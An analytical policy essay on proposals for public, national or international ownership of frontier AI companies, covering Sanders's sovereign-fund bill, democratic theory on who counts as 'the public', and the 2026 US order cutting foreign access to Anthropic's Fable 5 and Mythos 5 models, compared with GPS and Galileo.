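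Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and a fund that owned half of every leading American developer would be unusually well placed to slow them all together. But his bill bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that has "the effect of coordinating" their competitive conduct. A joint slowdown could easily count as coordination, and if the commission slowed only one company, the others would overtake it.

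### What the fund could pay

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, less running costs, on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. That is about $350 billion a year, or just over $1,000 for each of some 340 million Americans.

The money would be hard to raise. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders said it would come from the companies' dividends but conceded that many AI firms make no profit yet. Roll Call also reported that the fund could not sell its shares. Since private shareholders would receive the same dividend per share as the fund, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year for the fund to get its $350 billion. Large listed American companies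 pay a little over 1% of their market value in dividends each year. At 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 a person. The companies' value would also probably fall once investors knew that half or more of the directors could put other aims before profit.

Sanders told the Associated Press that the public would lose no money "even if there is a bust in the bubble". That is true in that the government would have paid nothing for the shares, but households that relied on the payments would lose income, and Congress would face pressure to rescue the companies. The bill's ban on bailouts covers only those paid for with the fund's own money. In October, House progressives drafted a separate resolution against any federal bailout of AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself*.

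The bill, listed in the U.S. Senate's official record as S. 4825, has made little progress. In mid-August the legislation tracker BillTrack50 showed it in the Senate Finance Committee, with Sanders as its only sponsor. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The new Congress would therefore be more receptive to a new version, though Trump could veto it. Sanders seems to be prioritising another bill, however. Early in December he planned to declare AI a national emergency and to reintroduce next year a bill to suspend the development of advanced AI, according to HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială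 drept urgență națională*, a Romanian report based on Axios.

### Five per cent, and the stakes Washington already holds

OpenAI has discussed a much smaller transfer. The Financial Times reported in July that the company was in early talks to give the government 5% of its shares, a stake that would have been worth $42.6 billion (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). OpenAI's executives suggested that the other leading American AI companies also give 5%, and that a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund hold the shares. Alaska's fund invests the state's oil wealth and supports a yearly payment to residents, which was $1,000 in 2025.

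If OpenAI alone took part and the fund paid out 5% a year, each American would get about $6. If every company in Sanders's estimate gave 5% of its shares, the figure would be about $100. The bigger difference is in control, since the reports of the talks mention no public say over what the companies build. Sanders suspects executives of hoping to "buy off the public". The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reported that Altman first raised the idea in 2025, and suggested that a stake could shield the company from later regulation. In October, Trump still described deals with OpenAI and Anthropic as something he might consider.

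His administration already holds shares in 41 companies, according to a count by the libertarian Cato Institute reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest is a stake of almost 10% in Intel, which cost the government $8.9 billion. Congress authorised the 2008 bank rescue, but Cato's Tad DeHaven told CBS that Congress had not approved the present stakes. Public ownership is less accountable when a president can buy into companies without a vote in the legislature than it would be under Sanders's commission.

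The US government may take a stake in Nvidia next. Trump said in November that he had thought about it and that it was "probably not too late". White House officials said on 1 December that he was seriously interested but had not raised the idea with the company, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, objected that Nvidia did not need government aid.

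The government already has influence over Nvidia without owning any shares. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November. According to Lau and colleagues, the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied it directly. Huang denies that Trump put pressure on the board. If the lobbying influenced the board, Trump had more effect on who runs Nvidia than most large shareholders could hope to have.

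Kalash sees the same trend in other countries. India may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, which has used public compute, and the Gulf states build AI with capital from their sovereign wealth funds. He also mentions the EU's spending on AI computing centres. He concludes that the nationalisation of AI "has already begun", but his definition of nationalisation includes subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts. If nationalisation means a transfer of shares or assets to the state, India's plan is a small, partial case and the EU's spending does not count.

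### The case for ownership

The financial argument is that citizens should share in the wealth that AI produces. Sanders bases this on the claim that AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge, and others base it on the public money spent on research, chips and power lines. The advantage of shares over an ordinary profits tax is that they gain value as soon as investors expect profits, perhaps years before a company owes any tax. Trump claims that the Intel stake has already gained $60–70 billion. But a fund that cannot sell its shares loses most of this advantage, because it has to wait for dividends, and a company that can pay large dividends could usually pay a profits tax as well.

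Control is a better reason for owning shares. A director sees a company's plans beforehand and can vote against a product that no law forbids, while a regulator normally learns of a decision after it has been made and must show that it broke a rule. This matters because AI changes faster than legislation. It is also why Sanders, who said he wants the public to be able "to stand up and say no", insists on voting shares and sees a 5% stake without votes as a different kind of proposal.

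Kalash adds that a public stake might also benefit the companies, which are asking people to trust them in schools, hospitals and courts at a time when many distrust technology companies. Giving up a little equity could cost them less than a break-up or punitive rules. This argument can also count against public ownership, because a company might offer shares to avoid something stricter.

### Capture, conflicts of interest and slower progress

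The strongest objections concern conflicts of interest, because a state that profits from a company has a reason to go easy on it. DeHaven compares such a government to a referee with a stake in one of the teams. Kalash, who supports public stakes, agrees that a government cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once unless it keeps those roles strictly apart.

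The US government's financial interest in chip exports already conflicts with its role in restricting them. It limits sales of advanced chips to China for security reasons, but under a January 2026 rule it also takes a share of the proceeds when it approves sales of certain AI chips there. Mint's *Maybe I should do it* puts that share at around 15–20%. Refusing a licence therefore costs the Treasury money, and it would cost the government more if it owned a stake in Nvidia. Trump would also have a personal conflict of interest, because his disclosures showed that he owned about 370,000 Nvidia shares at the end of September.

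Kalash would make the state a passive owner. An independent fund would hold the shares, with capped votes or none, and the companies would get no exemption from competition law or liability and no preference in government contracts. These safeguards reduce the conflict of interest, but they also remove the control that Sanders wants. A public owner with more power over a company can do more from inside to protect the public, but it also bears more responsibility when the company does harm. The Sanders bill would give the votes to a separate commission, in an attempt to keep public control while reducing the conflict. The commission's independence would depend on who was appointed, and the commission would sit inside the Treasury Department, which would benefit from the dividends.

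The government could also use its votes for its own ends. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon two uses of Claude because the Pentagon did not choose its directors. A commission that elected half the board and included a national-security representative might have quietly dropped those limits, or it might have defended them, since public safety is one of its aims. Either way, Americans who feared surveillance would have had one fewer independent institution between themselves and the government. A full takeover would make this worry much greater.

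Reason adds that politicians raid wealth funds, citing Alaska, whose government has used money from the fund for its own budget, and Russia, which has drained its fund for the war in Ukraine. Russia is a weak comparison for a country with a working legislature. Alaska is a fairer warning, because its annual payment to residents fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 a year later. Norway has stricter spending limits, but its politicians still argue about which companies are ethical enough for the fund to own. Sanders cites Norway and Alaska as models, though both spread their money over many industries and countries. His fund would own half of each of a few companies in one industry, so a fall in AI stocks would reduce the value of the whole fund.

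Others fear public ownership would slow the technology down. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observes that every major technological revolution prompts calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety, jobs or shared wealth. The pattern is real, but it doesn't show that the calls were always wrong. The United States has kept the Tennessee Valley Authority in public ownership, for example.

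Under the Sanders bill, a start-up with $199 million in AI receipts would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half its shares. Investors in a company worth $5 billion would lose about $2.5 billion when it crossed the line, so some companies would stop growing just short of it or try to move abroad, though the bill has rules to prevent such moves. Paying staff in shares would also dilute the owners twice, once for the employee and once for the Treasury. Raising the required share gradually as receipts grow would reduce the first problem. How much the whole objection matters depends on whether faster progress is desirable, and Sanders, who wants to suspend the development of advanced AI, would not accept that it is.

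### Regulation and purpose trusts

Congress could achieve most of the intended benefits of public ownership without owning the companies. It could tax AI profits and pay every citizen from the proceeds. Amodei has suggested financing a basic income through taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. Congress could also require safety tests before release or forbid particular uses. Such a law would cover every company that sells in the country, including foreign companies and those with receipts under $200 million, and a company could challenge a decision in court, as Anthropic did. Kalash wants governments to set rules on content, safety and liability by law rather than through shareholder pressure.

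Regulation is also open to capture, because companies lobby their regulators, and it works poorly against dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. A golden share, which would let the government veto the release of a dangerous model, could fill part of that gap. The government would receive no dividends from the share, so it would have no money at stake in approving a release. It would still need staff who understood the model well enough to know when to refuse.

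A *purpose trust* would protect a company's aims without giving the state any ownership or control. Trustees usually hold property for the benefit of particular people, but in a purpose trust they hold it for a stated purpose, such as the safe development of AI, and are legally bound to that purpose. In 2022, the family of Patagonia's founder put all the clothing company's voting shares, 2% of the total, into a purpose trust, giving it control of the company. They gave the other 98% to a non-profit that spends the dividends on the environment.

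Anthropic has a version of this in its Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and a special class of shares lets them elect some of its directors, with the aim of eventually electing a majority. This arrangement avoids the conflict between the roles of shareholder and regulator, and the trustees stay in place when the government changes. However, they are not accountable to the public, who cannot question them or vote them out, and a trust with no profits to distribute gives citizens no income. OpenAI's non-profit board also had a public purpose, but it could not prevent Altman's return after dismissing him. A trust might do better if the law made its powers hard to amend and gave a public official the right to sue trustees who neglected its purpose.

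## Whether a system owned by one nation is public

Sanders would give the American public ownership of half of every large American AI company. A supporter of international ownership could reply that this would not make the companies public, because whoever controls a public system must answer to everyone it affects (premise 2), and a commission in Washington would answer only to Americans (premise 3). The two sides disagree about whether "the public" means the members of one state or everyone a system affects.

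### Members, or everyone affected

On the membership view, something is public if the people of a state pay for it and control it through their government. The British Library is public in this sense. A Japanese scholar may read there but cannot vote for the Parliament that funds it, yet people still consider the library public.

Defining "public" by the people affected gives a different result in at least one case. The library holds Ethiopian manuscripts that British troops took from the fortress of Maqdala in 1868. Ethiopians who want them back have more at stake than most people in Britain, but only British voters can remove the politicians who set the library's legal powers. On this view, the library is accountable to the right people for its opening hours but not for the manuscripts.

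Premise 2 is false as a definition, because people call the British Library public regardless of whether its trustees answer to Ethiopians. A supporter could stipulate a stricter meaning, but redefining the word gives nobody a reason to change who owns anything. The premise is more interesting as a moral claim that whoever controls a system ought to answer to everyone it affects, whether or not the system is called public. Democratic theorists have debated this claim for decades, usually about governments.

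### The all-affected principle

They call it the *all-affected principle*. In the rough version that Lagerspetz (2015) states and then criticises in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, everyone affected by a decision should have a right to take part in making it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces the principle's appeal to a basic intuition that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because without one they are exposed to forces they can hardly control.

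The principle may also solve the *boundary problem*, the question of who belongs to the group that decides. A vote cannot settle this, because someone would first have to decide who may vote, which raises the same question again. David Miller, an Oxford political theorist, gives the two standard examples in favour of the principle in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (ed. Bowman, 2022). Parliaments once made laws for women without letting them vote, and a state can build a nuclear power station just inside its border without asking the people on the other side.

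In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, Goodin (2007) argued that the principle covers far more people than the neighbours. His reasoning, which Lagerspetz reconstructs, also applies to AI. Suppose a government has enough compute either to improve its model's Swahili or to build a tool that helps Americans file their taxes. If it builds the tax tool, nothing changes for Swahili speakers. So if only the people whose lives a decision changes may vote on it, Swahili speakers have a right to vote only if the government ends up choosing to improve the Swahili, and nobody can know who is entitled to vote until the vote is over.

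To avoid this, the principle has to include everyone whom any possible decision could affect. But the government could have used the same chips to benefit almost anyone, and the same is true of its money and staff time. Everyone therefore has a possible interest in nearly every decision. Goodin accepted that, in principle, the world should therefore give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

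Many readers take this as a refutation. Robert Dahl, the American theorist who gave the principle its best-known formulation in 1970, was himself uneasy when a Latin American friend suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) still defended a worldwide franchise as the ideal but granted that it might be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable while people care so little about distant strangers.

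The objection is weaker for frontier AI than for a town's parking rules, because people in nearly every country use the leading models or compete with people who do. It still applies to many individual decisions about these models. For example, a Peruvian has no obvious claim to vote on the price of a subscription in Japan.

Goodin argues that including too many people in a vote does no harm, because those with no stake in the question will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. Lagerspetz replies that real voters also act on prejudice and on preferences about how others should live. If a decision affects a thousand people and a million others can also vote on it, the thousand no longer govern themselves. For example, a worldwide vote on what a model may tell gay teenagers about relationships could easily go badly for them.

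Another of Lagerspetz's criticisms matters more for international ownership. Giving everyone a vote on everything is impossible, so any real institution can only approximate it, and the all-affected principle provides no way to measure which approximation is closest. The principle therefore does not imply that the largest feasible group should decide. A body of thirty states would include more of the people affected than one state would, but thirty rich states could agree to exclude everyone else. The principle counts against leaving the decision to one nation, but it does not show that joint ownership by some nations would be better.

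Some theorists would give each person votes in proportion to what they have at stake. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* that this fits best if democracy is a way of adding up interests. A translator whose trade a model is destroying would then have more say than someone who uses it twice a year. But there is no agreed way to measure these stakes, and the company's shareholders could claim that theirs are very large.

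### Fair treatment without a vote

Miller questions whether having an interest in a decision gives anyone a right to help make it. Job candidates have a great deal at stake, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. They have a claim to fair consideration, and people in their position only sometimes have a claim to a hearing or a vote as well. Similarly, a Kenyan hospital that relied on an American public model could demand notice and a chance to object before the US government withdrew it, without demanding a share in the system.

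This is plausible, but a rejected candidate can go to court if the committee discriminated against her. The Kenyan hospital might have no court to go to, because most countries' courts will hear claims against a foreign state over its commercial dealings but not over its acts as a government. The hospital would then depend on that state's goodwill for fair consideration.

The main rival to the all-affected principle is the *all-subjected principle*, under which everyone who has to obey a law should have a vote on it. Lagerspetz illustrates it with Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that women who could be sent to the scaffold should also be able to enter the legislature. Defenders of the principle argue that laws backed by force threaten people's autonomy, and that a vote gives them some protection. They also like that it seems to leave electorates roughly as they are.

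Goodin and Gustaf Arrhenius, in Bowman's volume, doubt that it does, because the USA PATRIOT Act forbids anyone in the world to give material support to terrorists, so everyone is subject to it. Miller replies that few foreigners know about such laws, and that the subjection that matters shapes a person's life by opening some options and closing others.

How the all-subjected principle applies to AI depends on what counts as a law. Ludvig Beckman, writing in the same volume, counts any rules of conduct that belong to an organised system, with procedures for making and revising them and someone with the authority to decide. An AI provider's usage rules seem to fit, since the provider publishes them, revises them and suspends the accounts of people who break them. Foreign users might then have a claim to a say in the rules. Those who could easily switch to another model would have a weaker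 claim, much like tourists, who in Miller's view consent to a country's laws by entering it. But the principle would give no claim to some of the people with most to fear, such as a Kenyan whose messages an American agency sorted with an AI model, because she would not be subject to any of the model's rules.

Miller and Goodin also disagree about whether the state is the right unit. Goodin thinks electorates followed territory because people used to deal mostly with those nearby, so living close together was a good sign that their decisions would affect one another. It is a poor sign when a data centre in Virginia can serve users in Nairobi. Miller thinks states still have an advantage because their citizens decide many issues together over many years, so those who lose one vote can expect to win another, and they trust each other enough to accept a defeat. A world electorate for AI would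 lack both that expectation and that trust, and Kenyans would have fewer than one vote in a hundred.

Miller's objections defeat premise 2 as it stands, but not the weaker claim that people whose lives an AI system deeply shapes should be able to make its controllers hear them and treat them fairly, wherever they live. This claim requires much less than a vote for everyone, but still more than any of the American proposals for public ownership would give foreigners.

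### The argument from collective knowledge

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a New York Times essay published before he introduced his bill, Sanders gives a reason for public ownership that does not depend on who is affected. AI companies trained their models on books, songs, code, research and conversations that people produced over generations, mostly without asking or paying them. He considers this accumulated knowledge a public resource and argues that "when a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth".

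He describes the resource as "the collective knowledge of humanity" and concludes that the wealth must benefit humanity, but a few paragraphs later the payments go to the American people. The company proposals he cites in support are also national in scope. OpenAI suggested a fund for "every citizen", and Anthropic suggested "national sovereign wealth funds".

His comparisons with Norway and Alaska don't help here. Norway's oil lay under its own part of the seabed, so a national fund matched a national resource. The text that trained the leading models came from all over the world, including Japanese physics papers and Nigerian novels, so even if it is comparable to oil, it doesn't belong to the United States alone.

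The size of each payment depends heavily on which public receives the money. The fund's 5% payout of $350 billion a year would give each American about $1,000, or each of the world's 8.2 billion people about $43. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so an equal worldwide payment would send about $335 billion abroad. If the fund received only the $70 billion that ordinary dividends would bring in, each person on Earth would get less than $9.

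Forty-three dollars would mean little to most Americans, but for someone living on $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, it would be about two weeks' income, and more where prices are low. The worldwide payment would therefore probably do more good, though it would be much harder to get through Congress.

Sanders could defend the American fund on other grounds. American taxpayers paid for much of the early research, American towns live with the data centres, and Congress has a special duty to its own voters. These are reasonable grounds for an American share, but they have nothing to do with the collective knowledge of humanity.

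He could also say that other countries are free to set up their own funds. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?*, an August 2026 post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, quotes Todd Tucker, who favours public stakes in AI companies, on this possibility. Tucker thinks any country could demand shares as a condition of operating there, but that a lasting arrangement would probably give a company's home country more. The shares would have to be divided somehow, since two countries that each took half would leave nothing for a third. But giving the home country more rewards it for having the company's headquarters, regardless of who wrote the text the company trained on. Countries with small markets would also have little to bargain with.

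It is less clear what contributing to this knowledge entitles anyone to. One could argue that it entitles them to nothing, since an engineer who uses calculus owes no fee to Newton's heirs and doesn't stop anyone else from using it. This argument is convincing for old and freely shared knowledge, but less so for recent work under copyright, especially when the model competes with the people it learned from, as it does with translators.

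Those people may well have a claim to compensation, but it would go to particular authors in unequal amounts. Roughly half of all websites are in English, but fewer than one person in five speaks it, so paying people by contribution would favour English speakers and the well educated. Equal payments need a different basis, such as the idea that knowledge is inherited from the dead and no living person has a better claim to it than anyone else. On that basis, everyone in the world should get an equal share, and neither basis would justify limiting payments to Americans.

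A good claim to payment does not by itself justify ownership. A novelist whose book becomes a film gets a fee and perhaps royalties, but no seat on the studio's board. Researchers, investors and chipmakers also contributed to AI, and Sanders does not explain why humanity's knowledge should be worth exactly half of the result. His argument supports a share of the income, of uncertain size, much better than it supports legal title. Governments could pay that share from a tax without taking ownership.

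Contributing to a system is an even weaker basis for control over it. A farmer who has never written anything online could still lose her market to competitors with better AI. Her claim to a say comes from how the system affects her, regardless of what she contributed.

### A test of national control

Premise 3 is about what happens when one state "holds" a system, and legal title is a poor guide to whether a state does. A better test is whether a single state could, without the consent of anyone outside it, withdraw the system from foreign users, change how the system behaves, or read what those users have typed. If it could do any of these, the system is national to that extent, whoever owns it and however many people use it. GPS, which the American military runs for the whole world, is national in this sense. The table applies the test to three forms of ownership and to an open-weight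 model that users run themselves.

| System | Could one state withdraw it? | Could it change it? | Could it read users' data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private American company | Yes, by restricting exports | Only by law or pressure, which the company can contest | Yes, through legal process |
| System that the American government owns | Yes | Yes | Yes, within American law |
| System that ten states own jointly | Not by voting, but the host state could cut the power | Not by voting | Perhaps, if it hosts the machines |
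| Open-weight model on a user's own machines | No | No | No |

A private American system already fails much of the test. The US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets it use a warrant to demand data that an American provider stores abroad. Changing a model is harder for the government, as Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms showed.

State ownership would remove that obstacle, since there would be no separate company to refuse. Only domestic law would limit the government, and domestic law tends to protect citizens better than foreigners. The American constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, for instance, largely does not cover foreigners abroad. So premise 3 is broadly right about state-owned systems, but much of it is also true of private ones. For a foreign user, a change from private to national ownership would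 turn one state's partial control of the system into almost complete control.

Joint ownership does better, depending on the details. If ten states held equal shares and major decisions needed seven votes, no member could cut off the others by its vote alone. But the state hosting the machines could still send in the police or switch off the electricity. The owners could run copies in several countries to prevent this, but each host might then secretly copy and alter the weights. Giving each member a veto would also prevent any state from changing the system alone, but it would let any state block a repair that the other nine wanted.

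The test also has a gap, because it covers only states acting alone. Seven of the ten members could agree to cut off a non-member country. It would make little difference to people in that country whether one government or seven had withdrawn the system.

Downloaded open-weight models qualify as public most easily, even when a private company made them. If a model is small enough to run locally, its users can escape another state's control without an international owner, though they gain no say over the next version.

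### Whether foreigners would trust a state's AI

One objection to national ownership is that it would drive foreign users away. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* observes that some Europeans already worry about their privacy on ChatGPT, or fear that the US government could cut them off. The blogger argues that they would probably worry more if that government owned shares in OpenAI. He expects trust to matter more over time, because once most models can do what most people need, users will choose based on cost and on which company and government they trust. When he asked Tucker whether public stakes would lead people to prefer their own nation's AI, Tucker answered "Possibly" and said some of this was already happening.

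The prediction is reasonable, though the post offers no survey or sales figures to support it. Private ownership does not guarantee trust either. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, says its employees own it, but several governments have kept it out of their mobile networks because they fear Beijing's power over it. Foreigners seem to fear the state's power to give orders most, and a small non-voting stake would add little to that power.

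A stake could even make withdrawal less likely in ordinary times, since a government that received half of OpenAI's dividends would lose money by cutting off Europe. In a serious crisis, the money would probably not matter. The trust objection is therefore strongest against voting shares and full takeovers, which are also the forms of ownership that give a nation's own citizens the most control.

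The blogger also doubts that public ownership would bring democratic control at home, because he expects a few government experts to make technical decisions without much transparency. If he is right, premise 3 is too optimistic, and a nationally owned system might be more accountable to officials than to the nation.

### Private inspectors and treaties

An alternative is to leave ownership unchanged and have independent private bodies supervise the companies. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, sees no current path to global AI governance, given the rivalry between the United States and China. He argues that private governance is the approach most likely to help countries cooperate in the long run, because private organisations work across borders more easily than governments.

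Under his proposal, a government commission would license several private regulators. Each AI developer could choose one, which would set safety standards and audit the developer every year. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing its models. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient regulator, the commission could revoke that regulator's licence, and every developer the regulator had certified would then lose the protection.

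Shipping partly supports the claim about borders. Lloyd's Register, a British organisation, inspects ships for many of the states whose flags they fly, and those states don't have to own the ships. But in Ball's scheme a private regulator gets its authority from a single government, which can take it away. A Kenyan with a complaint about a certified model would have no more standing before an American commission than before Congress. The scheme also mainly covers physical injury and property loss, and would not stop a government from withdrawing a model.

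A regulator's authority would be less national if several governments licensed it and any of them could start an investigation. Outsiders would then have some real power over a company they did not own. That would satisfy much of the weaker version of premise 2, so supporters of international ownership need to show why this power would not be enough.

A state could also bind itself by treaty. The United States could own a model and promise other countries not to withdraw it without a year's notice, not to alter it secretly and not to read their citizens' data. An international court could hear complaints. On paper, the system would pass the test of national control even though the United States still owned it.

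A later government could still leave the treaty, and there is a democratic argument for letting it do so. Goodin holds that a sovereign people cannot bind its successors, because each generation is equally entitled to make its own laws. He compares a people that gives up all future choice to a person who sells himself into slavery. He makes an exception for a people that hands authority to a larger body, if that body responds democratically to the wishes of that people as well as others. A permanent promise to a council of foreign ministers would probably not meet that condition.

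Most treaties therefore allow members to leave. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, can leave on three months' notice if they judge that extraordinary events have endangered their supreme interests. A notice period would still help a foreign hospital, which could use the time to move to another system, but it would help less if no other system was nearly as good.

A jointly owned body would face the same difficulty, because states would create it by treaty and could leave it. Its advantage would have to be that a departing state could not take the whole system with it. If the weights and enough chips to run them were already in several countries, the remaining members could keep the system running. But a national owner could also place a working copy abroad, under foreign guard, as security for its promise. Either arrangement would protect users better than a promise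 alone, and the protection would come from where the copies and chips were rather than from who owned the system.

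## Systems that one state controls and the world uses

The world already depends on several systems that one state can direct, and their history shows how that control affects foreign users. In June 2026 the US government closed two AI models to foreigners, although it owned no shares in their developer. It has offered GPS free to everyone for decades, but for years it deliberately degraded the civilian signal. Several Chinese companies and a group of Swiss public institutions publish the weights of their models, which leaves their governments less able to withdraw access.

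### The American order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 went to selected organisations that defend computer systems. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, because it feared that users could get around the safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff.

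Accounts differ on when the models went offline because of time zones. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates the suspension to the day after the order, while Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reports that Anthropic announced it late on the Friday night. Anthropic's status notice, reproduced in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), is timed at 00:50 on 13 June, which IsDown's log gives as Universal Time. It was then 8:50 pm on 12 June in Washington.

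The notice came three and a half hours after the order, although the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the department had allowed only 90 minutes. Anthropic may have switched the models off before it posted the notice. Customers who used them through Amazon's cloud may have had a little longer, since the copy of Amazon's notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) is timestamped 9:26 pm.

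The department used an *"is informed" letter*, which it can send to tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains how such a letter could also apply inside the United States. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country counts as a *deemed export* to that person's home country. One letter could therefore cover both a user in Nairobi and an Indian engineer in San Francisco.

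The order left citizens and lawful residents of the United States free to use both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It could therefore be sure of blocking foreigners only by blocking all users.

The department's authority to do this is doubtful. Users of Fable 5 receive answers and never see the weights, and the department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, cites three official opinions to that effect from between 2009 and 2014. It also cites a bill before Congress that would give the department authority over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had it. One of the two provisions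 in the letter concerns military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet the order applied equally to Canadians.

In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked the department to justify its decision. One of their questions was whether unrestricted open-weight models could do the same things. Five days later Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued. Anthropic itself complied and negotiated. The weakness of the legal case for the decision was little help to foreign users, because the company obeyed within hours and a lawsuit can take months.

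The department eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". All of them were American, as Chatham House observes, and Fable 5 remained offline. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 18 full days offline.

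When users got the model back, Anthropic had added a stricter filter, which by its own account also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. The company had also promised the government more access to future models before their release. Lutnick wrote that his officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. By the test of national control, one state had withdrawn the system and then influenced how it behaved for everyone, and no other government had a vote on either step.

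### What Europe lost

The immediate economic damage in Europe was small. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026), a Dutch commentary from the following Monday, pointed out that the models were only days old, so probably no European company had built its business on them. Older Claude models stayed available. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some organisations that had tested an earlier preview of Mythos, including Cisco, kept access to it.

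The more serious loss concerned ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, though accounts of it conflict. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) counts ENISA among the organisations that had Mythos and lost it. But Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, reported only an offer, whose terms the two sides were still discussing. According to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), the agency received Mythos 5 only in September, without the newer Mythos 5.1. So ENISA probably lost promised access rather than access it was already using. The order explains only part of the delay, because Anthropic and the EU also spent months arguing about the type and scope of access.

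European governments had little leverage. Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models* quotes the European Commission's demand that such measures "not be discriminatory against partners". The EU had to take the matter up with the White House. When the British government asked for an exemption, it was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web. From August the Commission could use the AI Act to demand access to models and make companies reduce their risks, but those powers apply to companies and can't force the US government to allow a sale.

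The order might have lasted longer if it had cut off only foreigners. Because Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, American businesses also lost Fable 5 and had reason to complain to their own government. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. A company that knows its users' nationality could obey the next order by cutting off foreigners alone, and fewer American voters would have reason to object.

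### GPS, and why Europe built Galileo

The US government also moved from blunt to selective control of GPS, which it owns and its military operates. Each GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver calculates its own location by comparing how long signals from at least four satellites took to arrive. Because the receiver sends nothing back, the operator can't charge or refuse individual users or learn where they are. The United States can withdraw or change GPS, but it can't read users' data through it, as it could through a hosted AI model.

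Until May 2000 the US military deliberately added errors to the civilian GPS signal, a practice called *Selective Availability*. Civilian receivers could be wrong by about 100 metres, while military receivers had the keys to correct the error. The policy was awkward even for the US government. The military turned the errors off during the 1991 Gulf War because it was short of military receivers and many soldiers were carrying civilian ones. In the 1990s another part of the government, the Coast Guard, broadcast corrections for ships that removed most of the error.

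President Clinton ended the practice at the start of May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved roughly tenfold overnight. In the same announcement he said the United States could now deny the signal region by region, which meant it could deny GPS to an enemy without making it worse for American drivers. In 2007 the government decided to buy future satellites without the feature that had degraded the civilian signal, which makes a return to the old policy unlikely but leaves regional denial possible.

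The European Commission proposed a separate system, Galileo, in 1999, while the GPS errors were still in place. One of its main arguments was that Europe's transport and emergency services should not depend on a foreign military, though Europe also wanted the contracts and the technical skills. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, after 17 years and roughly €10 billion. Most new phones now use it together with GPS, and often with the Russian and Chinese systems too. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, phones kept working with the other systems, and few people noticed.

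Europeans became less dependent on GPS without owning a share in it, because Galileo gave them a substitute that worked with the same receivers. This is a good argument against the need for international ownership, but it applies poorly to AI. A navigation system has a single function, and Galileo only had to perform it about as well as GPS. A European rival to Fable 5 would have to match a product that changes every few months, and a 17-year delay would make it useless.

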